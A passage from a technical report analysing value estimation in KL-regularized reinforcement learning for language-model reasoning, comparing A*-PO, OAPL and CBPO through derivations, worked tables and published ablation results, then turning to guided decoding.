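by the identity $J(\pi) = V^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. So a descent step on the regression loss is, on average, an ascent step on the KL-regularized objective, however wrong $\hat V$ may be. Brantley and colleagues prove the cancellation in the course of their Lemma 3, which concerns log-linear policies (those whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalization). The argument above uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so it applies to any differentiable policy.

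The error still changes the noise in the gradient. For example, at the start of training on the prompt with $p = 0.1$, a policy whose only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of answering correctly has a score of 0.9 for a correct response and −0.1 for a wrong one. The gradient from a single response, divided by the common factor $2\beta$, is as follows.

| $\hat V$ | From a correct response | From a wrong response | Mean | Standard deviation |
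|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none of 8 correct) | −0.900 | 0 | −0.090 | 0.270 |
| 0.247 (exact) | −0.678 | −0.025 | −0.090 | 0.196 |
| 0.477 (2 of 8 correct) | −0.471 | −0.048 | −0.090 | 0.127 |

The mean is the same in every row. Underestimating the value makes the gradient noisier here, but overestimating it makes the gradient less noisy, so an error early in training isn't always harmful. Near the optimum, an error does harm because it stops training from settling. At $\pi^*$, an exact value gives a gradient of zero for every response. With an error, each response still contributes $2\beta\varepsilon$ times its score, and these contributions keep disturbing the policy even though they average to zero.

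The cancellation also requires responses sampled from exactly the policy being updated. Brantley and colleagues split each batch of 256 responses into minibatches of 128, so the second update uses responses sampled from the policy before the first update. With so few updates per batch, the mean score stays close to zero.

### Two guarantees for A\*-PO

Brantley and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, nevertheless includes a term for the error in $\hat V$. The theorem assumes that the set of candidate policies contains $\pi^*$, that the scaled log-ratio $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is at most a constant $C_l$ in absolute value, and that the reference policy solves every prompt with probability at least $v_{\text{ref}}$.

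Lemma 5, described in the previous section, bounds the error in $\hat V$ on all prompts. It therefore also bounds the loss of $\pi^*$, which is $\varepsilon^2$.

The next assumption is that the learner has low regret, meaning that its total loss over $T$ rounds is not much higher than that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Its average loss is therefore not much above $\varepsilon^2$. Since the loss and $\varepsilon$ are both small, $\ln(\pi/\pi^*)$ must be small in mean square. The decoupling coefficient DC converts this into a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, but the conversion takes a square root, which weakens the bound.

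Finally, Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in average reward by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The second square root turns every term into a fourth root:

$$\text{shortfall in reward} \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac{\mathrm{DC}\cdot\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T\beta^2}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{\mathrm{DC}\; C_l^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{T\beta^2}\right)^{1/4} + \text{(value term)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is the total regret, and the shortfall is an average over the $T$ policies produced during training. The value term given earlier is proportional to $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many reference samples.

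Brantley and colleagues train with $\beta = 0.001$, which makes the bound weak because its factor $\beta^2$ is then one millionth. Since $T$ counts single responses, the second term falls below 1 only after about a million responses, even if every other factor in it is 1. Their runs on the MATH dataset make 25 passes over 7,500 prompts, which is fewer than 200,000 responses. The theorem shows that the required numbers are polynomial, but it cannot explain why those runs worked.

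Their Theorem 2 covers log-linear policies trained by online gradient descent, with one step on each fresh response. Because every step is on-policy, the error in $\hat V$ cancels on average, and neither $N$ nor $v_{\text{ref}}$ appears in the bound. The proof would also work with $\hat V = 0$ on every prompt. However, the theorem requires the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the score function, to stay bounded away from zero in every direction throughout training, and a policy that becomes nearly deterministic violates this condition.

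The theorems differ because Theorem 1 allows any low-regret learner, including one that refits on all past responses at every round. Most of those responses come from earlier policies, and the error doesn't cancel on them.

### Off-policy, the error remains

Let $q$ be the distribution of the stored responses to a prompt. Cheng and colleagues divide the loss by $\beta^2$, so that it compares log-ratios directly, and calculate the bias that the estimated partition function adds to the gradient:

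$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \hat L\big] - \nabla_\theta L = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \hat Z - \ln Z\big]\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

$L$ is the loss with the exact partition function, and $\hat L$ is the loss with the estimate $\hat Z$. The formula assumes that the samples behind $\hat Z$ are independent of the training responses.

When $q = \pi_\theta$, the last factor is zero, as before. Otherwise it is the direction that increases the average log-probability of the stored responses, which is the direction of supervised fine-tuning on them. The factor before it is negative on average by Jensen's inequality, so a descent step on average includes some supervised fine-tuning on all the stored responses, including the wrong answers. On a prompt where $\hat V$ is too high, this part of the step instead moves the policy away from the stored responses.

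To see the size of the effect, suppose $p = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$, and the policy can choose any success rate to minimize the loss over an unlimited supply of stored responses. In one case the responses come from the reference policy, so 10% are correct. In the other, 90% are correct.

| Correct out of 8 | $\hat V$ | Sum of requested probabilities | Success rate reached, 10% correct data | Success rate reached, 90% correct data |
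|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.639 | 0.295 | 0.627 |
| (exact value) | 0.247 | 1.000 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.911 | 0.489 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.294 |

With the exact value, training on either dataset gives the optimal success rate of 0.451. With $\hat V = 0$, the targets for all stored responses are too high by the same amount, and the policy fits best where it has the most data. It therefore keeps wrong answers likely and learns too little when trained on reference responses, but learns too much from the mostly correct data. An overestimate reverses both effects.

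For data from the reference policy, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the solution for any rewards. The ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the regression settles on satisfies

$$\ln \rho(y) + \tau \rho(y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \hat V(x)}{\beta},$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the requested probabilities sum to more than 1, $\tau$ is positive. Every ratio then falls short of its target, and the largest ratios fall short by the most. In the first row of the table, the ratio for correct answers is 2.95 instead of the requested 7.39, and the ratio for wrong answers is 0.78 instead of 1. If the sum is below 1, $\tau$ is negative and the policy overshoots, again most of all on high-reward responses.

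Sakhi and colleagues regard an underestimate as useful caution, because a policy trained on a few stale samples can easily concentrate on whichever scored highest. Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a constant can implement pessimism, which in offline reinforcement learning means being conservative where data are sparse. The calculation above supports this caution for data from the reference policy, but not for a buffer of mostly correct answers, where the same underestimate pushes the policy beyond the optimum.

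The expected bias in the gradient shrinks as $1/N$, but in an actual run each prompt has one stored $\hat V$, whose random error persists as long as the estimate is used. Cheng and colleagues include this error in their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of $J(\pi^*)$. The value error contributes $2\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error of $\hat V$ over the stored responses, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. The constant $C$ is a threshold on how many times more probable a response is under the trained policy than in the training data, and responses above it add a separate term.

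### Training on the samples that produced the estimate

Discarding the $N$ reference responses after computing $\hat V$ would be wasteful, so some methods also train on them. The estimate is then no longer independent of the data. A correct response raises the $\hat V$ of its own prompt and so lowers its own target. Cheng and colleagues show that this adds a covariance term to the gradient bias, at most

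$$\frac{2}{N Z}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|\;\big|W(y) - Z\big|\Big]$$

in size, where $W = e^{r/\beta}$ and $y$ comes from the reference policy. Like the original bias, it is of order $1/N$.

To fix this, they use a leave-one-out estimate, which computes the value for each response from the other $N-1$. In the earlier case of two correct responses out of eight, this raises the advantage of a correct response from 0.523 to 0.676 and lowers that of a wrong one from −0.477 to −0.519. The ordinary estimate therefore understates the gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses. The downward bias from the logarithm grows slightly because each estimate now uses seven samples instead of eight.

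The proof holds for fixed model parameters. After the first update, the parameters depend on the sampled responses, so leaving one response out no longer makes the estimate fully independent of it. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm stores one ordinary estimate per prompt. Their bound on the final shortfall doesn't assume independence, so it covers this choice.

### Estimating with one coefficient and training with another

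The algebra so far uses a single $\beta$ for both the value and the loss. Brantley and colleagues estimate the value with $\beta_1 = 0.5$ but train with $\beta_2 = 0.001$, so the target for the log-ratio becomes $(r - \hat V_{\beta_1})/\beta_2$. The targets below are for $p = 0.1$ and use exact values to exclude sampling error.

| $\beta_1$ (estimate) | $\beta_2$ (training) | Value | Target for a correct answer (nats) | Target for a wrong answer (nats) |
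|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | +2.3 | −998 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.247 | +753 | −247 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.159 | +841 | −159 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.551 | +2.2 | −2.8 |

No policy can reach a log-ratio of +753 nats on correct responses in general. These responses have a total probability of 0.1 under the reference policy, so a policy can make them at most ten times as likely overall. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-ratio over correct reference responses cannot exceed $\ln 10 = 2.3$. A policy could reach 753 nats only on particular long responses, by memorizing them. The stored value is 0.751 below the optimal value for $\beta = 0.001$, so the probabilities implied by the regression targets sum to about $e^{751}$.

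The regression therefore no longer describes a policy that training could fit. The on-policy gradient calculation still holds, because it allows an error of any size. On average, each update increases the KL-regularized objective with coefficient $\beta_2 = 0.001$, and $\hat V$ serves as a baseline. The loss can be expanded to make this plain:

$$\left(\beta_2 \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - A\right)^2 = A^2 - 2\beta_2 A \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta_2^2 \left(\ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad A = r - \hat V.$$

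The last term is small unless the log-ratio is in the hundreds. The middle term raises the log-probability of a correct response in proportion to $1 - \hat V$ and lowers that of a wrong one in proportion to $\hat V$. This is essentially REINFORCE with a baseline that A\*-PO computes in advance and never updates. The KL penalty is weak but still has an effect. Over a 10,000-token response, a change of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats, which contributes 0.1 to the expression inside the square.

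A baseline of 0.247 is also more practical than the matching value of 0.998. With a baseline of 0.998, a correct response would have an advantage of only 0.002 and a wrong one −0.998, so training would consist almost entirely of making wrong responses less likely. That gives the model little information about what to write instead.

However, the size of the regression loss no longer measures how well training has worked. Even if training succeeds and the policy always answers correctly, the loss on this prompt is about $0.753^2 = 0.57$, and nearly all of it comes from the mismatch between coefficients.

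Hugging Face's TRL training library now drops prompts with no correct sample by default. Its documentation page, *A2PO*, lists $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $\beta_2 = 0.001$ and eight samples as the standard settings. The dropped prompts have $\hat V = 0$, so a wrong response to one of them has an advantage of zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. Hugging Face also writes that A\*-PO cannot exceed the reference policy's pass@K, because the value comes entirely from reference samples. The gradient calculation contradicts this. For $p = 0.1$, pass@8 is 0.57, but the policy that maximizes the objective at $\beta_2 = 0.001$ is correct almost every time, and the on-policy updates lead toward it whatever the value of $\hat V$. Dropping prompts does limit which prompts the model trains on.

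### OAPL and CBPO

Two later methods use the same squared loss on off-policy data, where errors in the value matter more.

| | A\*-PO | OAPL | CBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Starting model | Copy of the trained model, refreshed at intervals | Starting model |
| Samples per estimate | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ | 0.5 and 0.001 | 1 and 0.001 | 0.2 for both |
| Training responses | One per prompt from the current policy | The samples behind the estimate | Demonstrations, reference samples, and all responses from training |
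| Lifetime of a value error | Whole run, but it cancels on average | Until the next refresh | Whole run |

Large training systems generate text with separate, faster software, whose copy of the model is often several updates old. Even with identical weights, the generating and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Other methods try to correct for these differences, but OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, makes the generating copy the reference policy and uses the probabilities from the generating software. It samples eight responses to a prompt from this copy, computes $\hat V$ from them, and regresses on the same eight. The refresh described earlier, which also discards the stored responses, comes after 50 updates in the mathematics experiments and after about 400 in the programming experiments, which had only two rounds of generation.

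Refreshing the reference compounds the tilt across rounds, which a fixed reference cannot do. If each round reached its optimum exactly with the same coefficient $\beta$, then $m$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ $m$ times, giving the tilted distribution of the original model with coefficient $\beta/m$. Starting from $p = 0.1$ with $\beta = 1$, the success rate would be 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.94 after five. A single round at $\beta = 0.2$ would also reach 0.94, but with eight samples its value estimate has a bias of −0.185, compared with −0.011 for the first round at $\beta = 1$.

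OAPL does not work in quite this way, because it trains with $\beta_2 = 0.001$. Sakhi and colleagues suggest that the larger $\beta_1$ helps by making $\hat V$ a deliberate underestimate. With both coefficients at 0.001 and a true success rate of 0.1, one correct response out of eight makes the requested probabilities sum to 0.8, which puts the regression in the regime where it overshoots. If none is correct, the sum is astronomically large, so chance alone would decide the regime for each prompt. With $\beta_1 = 1$, the estimate is far below the optimal value for $\beta_2$ unless all eight responses are correct, so the sum is above 1 and the regression is in the cautious regime.

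Cheng and colleagues' Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO) keeps the original model as the reference throughout and uses $\beta = 0.2$ for both purposes, so a policy could meet its targets if the values were exact. Because the reference never changes, stored responses don't go out of date. By the end of a run, the buffer holds up to 43 responses per prompt: 24 reference samples, three demonstrations from a larger model (two correct and one wrong), and 16 responses collected during training, four at a time. Training samples them uniformly. At most four of the 43 come from a recent version of the policy, so the mean score is not close to zero and value errors affect the average update.

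The frozen estimate matters most on hard prompts. If the true success rate is 2%, there is a 62% chance that all 24 reference responses are wrong. If we ignore CBPO's small reward for readable wrong answers, $\hat Z$ is then 1 when $Z$ is 3.95, and every target for that prompt is too high by 1.37 nats for the rest of training. The loss trains the policy to leave wrong answers at their original probability, when the correct target is about a quarter of it. For the two correct demonstrations, the target is 148 times the original probability instead of 38 times, although no policy could make correct answers as a whole more than 50 times as likely.

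## What training runs show about sample size and KL coefficient

Published training runs differ in how many samples the value estimate needs. In A\*-PO, accuracy levels off at about eight samples per prompt, while in CBPO it is still rising at 32. CBPO uses a smaller KL coefficient for its estimate and reuses old responses. Both choices should make errors in $\hat V$ more harmful, but no experiment separates their effects.

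### A\*-PO against PPO and GRPO

Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 7,500 high-school competition problems in the MATH training set. They tested the models on MATH500, which has 500 held-out problems. With the 7B model, A\*-PO took 11.0 hours on four GPUs, including the time to sample the reference responses. PPO took 20.5 hours and GRPO took 20.2. A\*-PO reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. At the two smaller sizes, the accuracies of the three methods were within about a percentage point of one another.

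The time saving was similar on longer responses. A\*-PO took 49 hours to train a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 88 hours for PPO and 90 for GRPO. All three runs used a context length of 16,384 tokens and 5,000 training problems. Average accuracy on four recent mathematics competitions rose from 15.2% to 21.6% with A\*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO.

These runs are better evidence that A\*-PO saves time than that it improves accuracy. Brantley and colleagues give no error bars, and with 500 test problems and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a score is about two points. Their GRPO baseline also drew only two responses per prompt, while Ritter and colleagues used eight for theirs. Still, estimates from eight samples were good enough for A\*-PO to match the standard methods.

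### Varying the number of samples in A\*-PO

Brantley and colleagues then varied $N$ from 1 to 32 with the 3B model on MATH. The regression loss fell consistently as $N$ grew, and the training reward almost always rose. MATH500 accuracy also rose but began to level off at $N = 8$.

They take the falling loss as a sign that $\hat V$ is getting closer to $V^*$. However, the loss measures something else at their settings. With a training coefficient of $\beta_2 = 0.001$, the log-ratio term is small, so the loss on a response is roughly $(r - \hat V)^2$. If the current policy answers the prompt correctly with probability $q$, the average over its responses is

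$$q(1-\hat V)^2 + (1-q)\hat V^2 = q(1-q) + (\hat V - q)^2.$$

The loss therefore depends on how far $\hat V$ is from the current policy's success rate, and $V^*$ does not appear in it. Random error in $\hat V$ still increases the loss. For example, a prompt might have a reference success rate of 0.5 and a current success rate of 0.66, close to the 3B model's MATH500 scores before and after training. With $\beta_1 = 0.5$ for the estimate, the expected loss is as follows.

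| $N$ | Variance of $\hat V$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.23 |

Even a perfect estimate of $q$ would leave a loss of 0.22, because individual answers are right or wrong at random. By $N = 8$, the noise in $\hat V$ adds only about a tenth of that. This would explain a plateau near eight samples without assuming anything about the accuracy of $V^*$. In on-policy training, $\hat V$ acts as a baseline whose error affects only the noise in the updates, and using more than eight samples reduces that noise very little. Real prompts have a wide range of success rates, so the table is only a rough guide.

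Brantley and colleagues offer a different explanation as a hypothesis. After training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt falls between the reference model's pass@4 and pass@8. They infer that $V^*$ should be at least about as high as pass@4, and that eight samples are enough to estimate a value of that size. This would make sense for a very small $\beta_1$, since the estimate then approaches pass@$N$. But at $\beta_1 = 0.5$, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 has a pass@4 of 0.94 and an optimal value of 0.72.

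Compute is another reason to stop at eight samples per prompt. Eight samples for each of 7,500 prompts make 60,000 responses, about a third of the 187,500 that A\*-PO generates in 25 passes of training. At $N = 32$, the estimates alone would require 240,000 responses.

### Varying the estimation coefficient in A\*-PO

In a separate sweep, Brantley and colleagues lowered $\beta_1$ from infinity, where $\hat V$ is the plain average reward, to 1/8. Smaller values gave a higher loss at the start of training and a lower loss at the end. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy improved as $\beta_1$ fell. Brantley and colleagues suggest that values below 1/8 might push the estimate above what the model can reach, which would hurt performance.

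The same formula for the loss accounts for the crossover. Suppose again that the reference success rate is 0.5, and that training raises the success rate on the prompt to 0.8. Ignoring sampling error:

| $\beta_1$ | Stored value | Loss at the start | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | 0.717 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1/4 | 0.831 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
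| 1/8 | 0.913 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

A lower $\beta_1$ raises the stored value, making it too high for the untrained policy but closer to the policy's eventual success rate. A\*-PO never updates its stored values, so a baseline closer to that eventual rate has an advantage late in training. On this reading, $\beta_1$ sets the height of the baseline, and the best setting depends on how much the model will improve. The sweep provides little evidence about which coefficient gives the most accurate estimate of its own $V^*$.

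### Dropping prompts with no correct sample

The reference samples also show which prompts the starting model cannot yet solve. The main A\*-PO results use every prompt, but Brantley and colleagues also tried removing prompts for which all $N$ responses were wrong, with $N$ ranging from 2 to 32. MATH500 accuracy stayed close to that of the unfiltered runs. Filtering with $N = 8$ cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy.

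Dropping these prompts avoids a lot of generation and loses little training signal, because wrong responses to them have zero advantage and correct ones are rare at first.

When $N$ is small, the filter often removes prompts that the reference policy can solve. A prompt it solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of being removed at $N = 8$ and an 81% chance at $N = 2$. Filtering also reverses the sign of the bias in the remaining estimates. For this prompt at $N = 8$ and $\beta_1 = 0.5$, the bias changes from −0.040 to +0.117.

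Ritter and colleagues used the same filter in their programming experiments, dropping every prompt for which none of eight responses was correct. Cheng and colleagues kept such prompts in CBPO, where more than a third of the training prompts had at most one correct response out of 24. The CBPO results therefore depend much more on how well the estimate works for hard prompts.

### Varying the number of samples in CBPO

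Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 mathematics prompts and tested it on 842 problems from AIME25, MinervaMath, AMC23 and MATH500. They scored each problem by the fraction of 32 sampled responses that were correct, then averaged the four benchmarks with equal weight. Averaged over five training seeds, the full method scored 44.57, compared with 42.24 for supervised fine-tuning followed by DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

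Two experiments vary the number of reference samples, $N$. In the first, only the number of samples used to compute $\hat Z$ changes. Every run has the same stored training responses, number of new responses, start of optimization and 1,280 optimizer steps. In the second, each prompt has a fixed budget of 40 responses, so a larger $N$ leaves fewer for the policy to generate during training.

| $N$ | Accuracy, only $N$ varied | pass@32, only $N$ varied | New responses in the fixed budget | Accuracy, fixed budget |
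|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.36 | 66.52 | 32 | 37.23 |
| 16 | 44.15 | 69.09 | – | – |
| 20 | – | – | 20 | 40.65 |
| 24 | 44.56 | 68.72 | 16 | 44.56 |
| 32 | 45.27 | 70.15 | 8 | 42.26 |

The first experiment is the most direct evidence that a better estimate improves the trained model. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 24 raised accuracy by 2.20 points, nearly as much as the full method's lead over the two-stage baseline. A further increase to 32 samples added 0.71 points.

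Cheng and colleagues ran each of these ablations once, with seed 42. Their five-seed results don't show how much a rerun would vary, because the reported spread is implausibly small. On AIME25, the standard deviation across five separately trained models is 0.06 points. Each model gave 32 responses to each of the 30 problems, or 960 in total, so one response is worth about 0.10 points. The five models would have had almost the same number of correct responses, but random sampling should change that number by several even when the same model is evaluated again.

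A more realistic, though rough, estimate assumes that the variance of one response's correctness on a given problem averages 0.1. Sampling alone then gives the four-benchmark average a standard error of about 0.35 points, and the difference between two runs a standard error of about 0.5. Variation between training runs would add to these errors. The gain of 1.79 points from 8 to 16 samples is probably real, but the later gains of 0.41 and 0.71 could be partly or wholly noise.

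In the fixed-budget experiment, 24 reference samples gave the best result, but this doesn't isolate the effect of sample size on the estimate, because using fewer reference samples also meant that optimization started earlier and made fewer updates after each round of generation. In a third experiment, with $N$ fixed at 24, raising the number of new responses from 16 to 32 increased accuracy from 44.56 to 46.43. Adding this gain of 1.87 to the first experiment's score for $N = 8$ gives a prediction of about 44.2 for 8 reference samples and 32 new responses, but the measured score was 37.23. Most of the shortfall must come from the schedule or the mix of training data, since the first experiment's score already includes the effect of the poorer estimate. For 32 reference samples and 8 new responses, the same calculation predicts 42.9, close to the measured 42.26.

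Cheng and colleagues also measured improvement over the reference policy on the training prompts, grouped by how many of the 24 reference responses were correct. In all five groups, the improvement grew with $N$, but by less at each step. Going from 24 to 32 samples added 0 to 1 points in each group, which they judged too little to justify generating a third more responses. They describe this as consistent with the plateau in A\*-PO. Both methods show diminishing returns, but CBPO gained most between 8 and 16 samples, where A\*-PO had already begun to level off.

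### Varying the KL coefficient in CBPO

CBPO uses the same $\beta$ for the estimate and the regression, so changing it alters both. Cheng and colleagues tried four values, again with one run each. The last two columns below were calculated for this report, assuming right-or-wrong rewards, to show the effect of $\beta$. The first is the optimal policy's success rate on a prompt with $p = 0.1$. The second is the error in $\ln \hat Z$ for the earlier example of a prompt with $p = 0.02$, when all 24 reference responses are wrong.

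| β | Accuracy | pass@32 | Optimal success rate, $p = 0.1$ | Error after 24 failures, $p = 0.02$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.84 | 66.59 | 0.9996 | −6.09 |
| 0.2 | 44.56 | 68.72 | 0.943 | −1.37 |
| 0.4 | 43.15 | 67.45 | 0.575 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 42.60 | 66.29 | 0.279 | −0.05 |

A large $\beta$ makes the optimal value easier to estimate but limits how much the optimal policy can improve on the reference. At $\beta = 0.8$, even a perfectly trained policy would solve the $p = 0.1$ prompt only 28% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly raises the optimal success rate, which is already 94%, but makes the error on the harder prompt more than four times as large. Given this trade-off, one would expect an intermediate $\beta$ to work best.

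Estimation error may not fully explain the drop at $\beta = 0.1$. Halving $\beta$ also doubles the gap between the targets for right and wrong answers, from 5 nats to 10, which could make the regression harder to fit. Repeating the run at $\beta = 0.1$ with several times as many reference samples would help separate the two causes. If estimation error caused the drop, accuracy should recover.

### OAPL

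For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with groups of eight responses and compared OAPL with a version of GRPO that corrects for slightly outdated data. OAPL had higher accuracy on all three test sets (AIME25, HMMT25 and BRUMO25) with one, five or ten attempts. These results average the highest accuracy reached in each of three runs. Training also remained stable when they refreshed the reference policy every 100 updates instead of every 50.

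For programming, a 14B model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if each of its shorter early responses counts as half.

OAPL therefore trains well off-policy with only eight samples per estimate, but its need for more is reduced by $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the estimate easier by keeping it fairly close to the group's average reward. With two correct responses out of eight, for example, $\hat V$ is 0.357 and the average is 0.25. OAPL also draws fresh samples after each refresh, whereas in CBPO an unlucky estimate lasts for the whole run.

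The experiments include no ablation of the group size or of the estimate itself. For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues searched over $\beta_1 = 1$ and 5 and $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and 0.001, and found $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$ best overall. They did no search for programming. At $\beta_1 = 5$, the estimate in the example above would be 0.269, almost the plain average. A run that replaced $\hat V$ with the plain average would show whether the exponential weighting contributes to OAPL's results.

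### Whether eight samples suffice

Part of the disagreement may come from the KL coefficient alone. On a prompt with $p = 0.1$, the root-mean-square error of $\hat V$ at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.20 with eight samples. At $\beta = 0.2$, it is 0.37 with eight samples, 0.25 with 16, 0.18 with 24 and 0.14 with 32. CBPO, at $\beta = 0.2$, thus needs about 24 samples on this prompt to match the accuracy A\*-PO gets from eight at $\beta = 0.5$.

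Errors of the same size in reward units would still not be equally harmful, because the regression target for the log-ratio divides the error by the KL coefficient. In CBPO, this turns an error of 0.18 into 0.9 nats. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyzes a related method that replaces the log-partition term with the average reward. Its bound on the regression loss depends on the coefficient in a similar way, with an estimation error $\varepsilon$ contributing terms of order $\varepsilon/\beta$ and $\varepsilon^2/\beta^2$. A\*-PO divides by a much smaller coefficient, but its on-policy updates cancel the error on average.

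A rerun of A\*-PO by Cheng and colleagues gives some support to the view that on-policy training tolerates a poor estimate. Using Qwen3-1.7B and the original settings, including eight samples, they obtained an average accuracy of 41.34 in a single run. DAPO averaged 41.37 over five seeds, so A\*-PO again matched a standard method, this time in a test by a different group. The on-policy version of CBPO, with 24 samples, scored 41.82 in a single run. Its 0.48-point lead over A\*-PO is much smaller than the 2.20-point difference between 8 and 24 samples in the full method. But A\*-PO and on-policy CBPO also use different coefficients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of samples.

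Reusing old responses improved CBPO's accuracy despite the added sensitivity to value errors. With 24 samples per estimate, keeping only the latest round of responses gave an accuracy of 43.07, keeping 16 rounds gave 43.60, and keeping all of them gave 44.56. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat this comparison at other values of $N$. If the estimate matters because of off-policy data, the benefit of keeping old responses should be smaller at $N = 8$, and on-policy CBPO should do about as well with 8 samples as with 24. Varying $N$ with and without old responses, at one fixed $\beta$, would test both predictions.

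For now, eight samples look sufficient for on-policy training with a coefficient around 0.5, and for OAPL with $\beta_1 = 1$ and periodic refreshes. They look insufficient for CBPO, which keeps hard prompts, uses $\beta = 0.2$ and trains on the same frozen estimates throughout.

None of the three papers compares $\hat V$ with a value computed from a much larger sample, so their evidence about its accuracy is indirect. A direct check could draw 1,000 responses for each of 200 prompts. The total of 200,000 is about half the 390,096 reference responses that Cheng and colleagues generated for one training run. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the rate estimated from 1,000 responses would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of about 0.02 in the estimate of $V^*$ at $\beta = 0.2$. Estimates for prompts with success rates well below 0.1% would remain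 uncertain, since most samples of 1,000 would contain no correct answer.

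## Estimating the value of partial responses for guided decoding

Given the optimal value of every partial response, a decoder could adjust the reference policy's token probabilities so that finished responses follow the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ exactly, without changing the model's weights. The same log-mean-exp formula can estimate these values, but decoding requires one for every candidate token at every position, which takes far more sampling than estimating one value per training prompt.

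### The value of a partial response

Let $s$ be a prompt together with the tokens written so far. Its partition function and optimal value are averages over the reference policy's completions of $s$:

$$Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \ln Z(s).$$

Before the first token, this is the whole-response formula that Brantley and colleagues use. After the last token, there is nothing left to average, so $V^*(s)$ is the reward.

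Write $sa$ for $s$ followed by the token $a$. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with $s$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,Z(s)/Z(x)$, and the same sum for $sa$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(sa)\,Z(sa)/Z(x)$. Dividing the second by the first,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{Z(sa)}{Z(s)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V^*(sa) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

$Z(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can multiply each reference probability by $Z(sa)$ and normalize. With a 0/1 reward, $Z(sa) = 1 + p(sa)(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, where $p(sa)$ is the success rate of reference completions after $a$.

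Zhou and colleagues point out that the formula depends on deterministic transitions, meaning that appending a token to a text always gives the same new text. If a random event came between tokens, such as an unpredictable reply from another program, the log-mean-exp would treat a lucky outcome as something the policy could choose.

### The cost of fresh rollouts

The direct way to estimate $Z(sa)$ is to sample several completions, called rollouts, from the reference policy after each candidate token. For a response of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, eight rollouts per candidate would mean 400 million rollouts. Considering only the 20 most probable tokens at each position reduces this to 80,000. Rollouts average about 250 tokens, so the decoder would still generate 20 million tokens to write 500, which is 40,000 times as many as ordinary generation. The total grows with the square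 of the response length.

There are two practical solutions. A decoder can choose among whole blocks of text or reasoning steps, so that it makes far fewer decisions, or a developer can train a network to predict the values. The *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) applies the log-mean-exp formula to reasoning steps. Q♯, a method by Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the values of single tokens.

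### Guidance by expected reward

Two earlier methods also use a trained network, but it predicts the plain average reward of reference completions, $\bar r(sa)$, instead of $V^*(sa)$. The decoder then samples from

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\bar r(sa)/\beta}.$$

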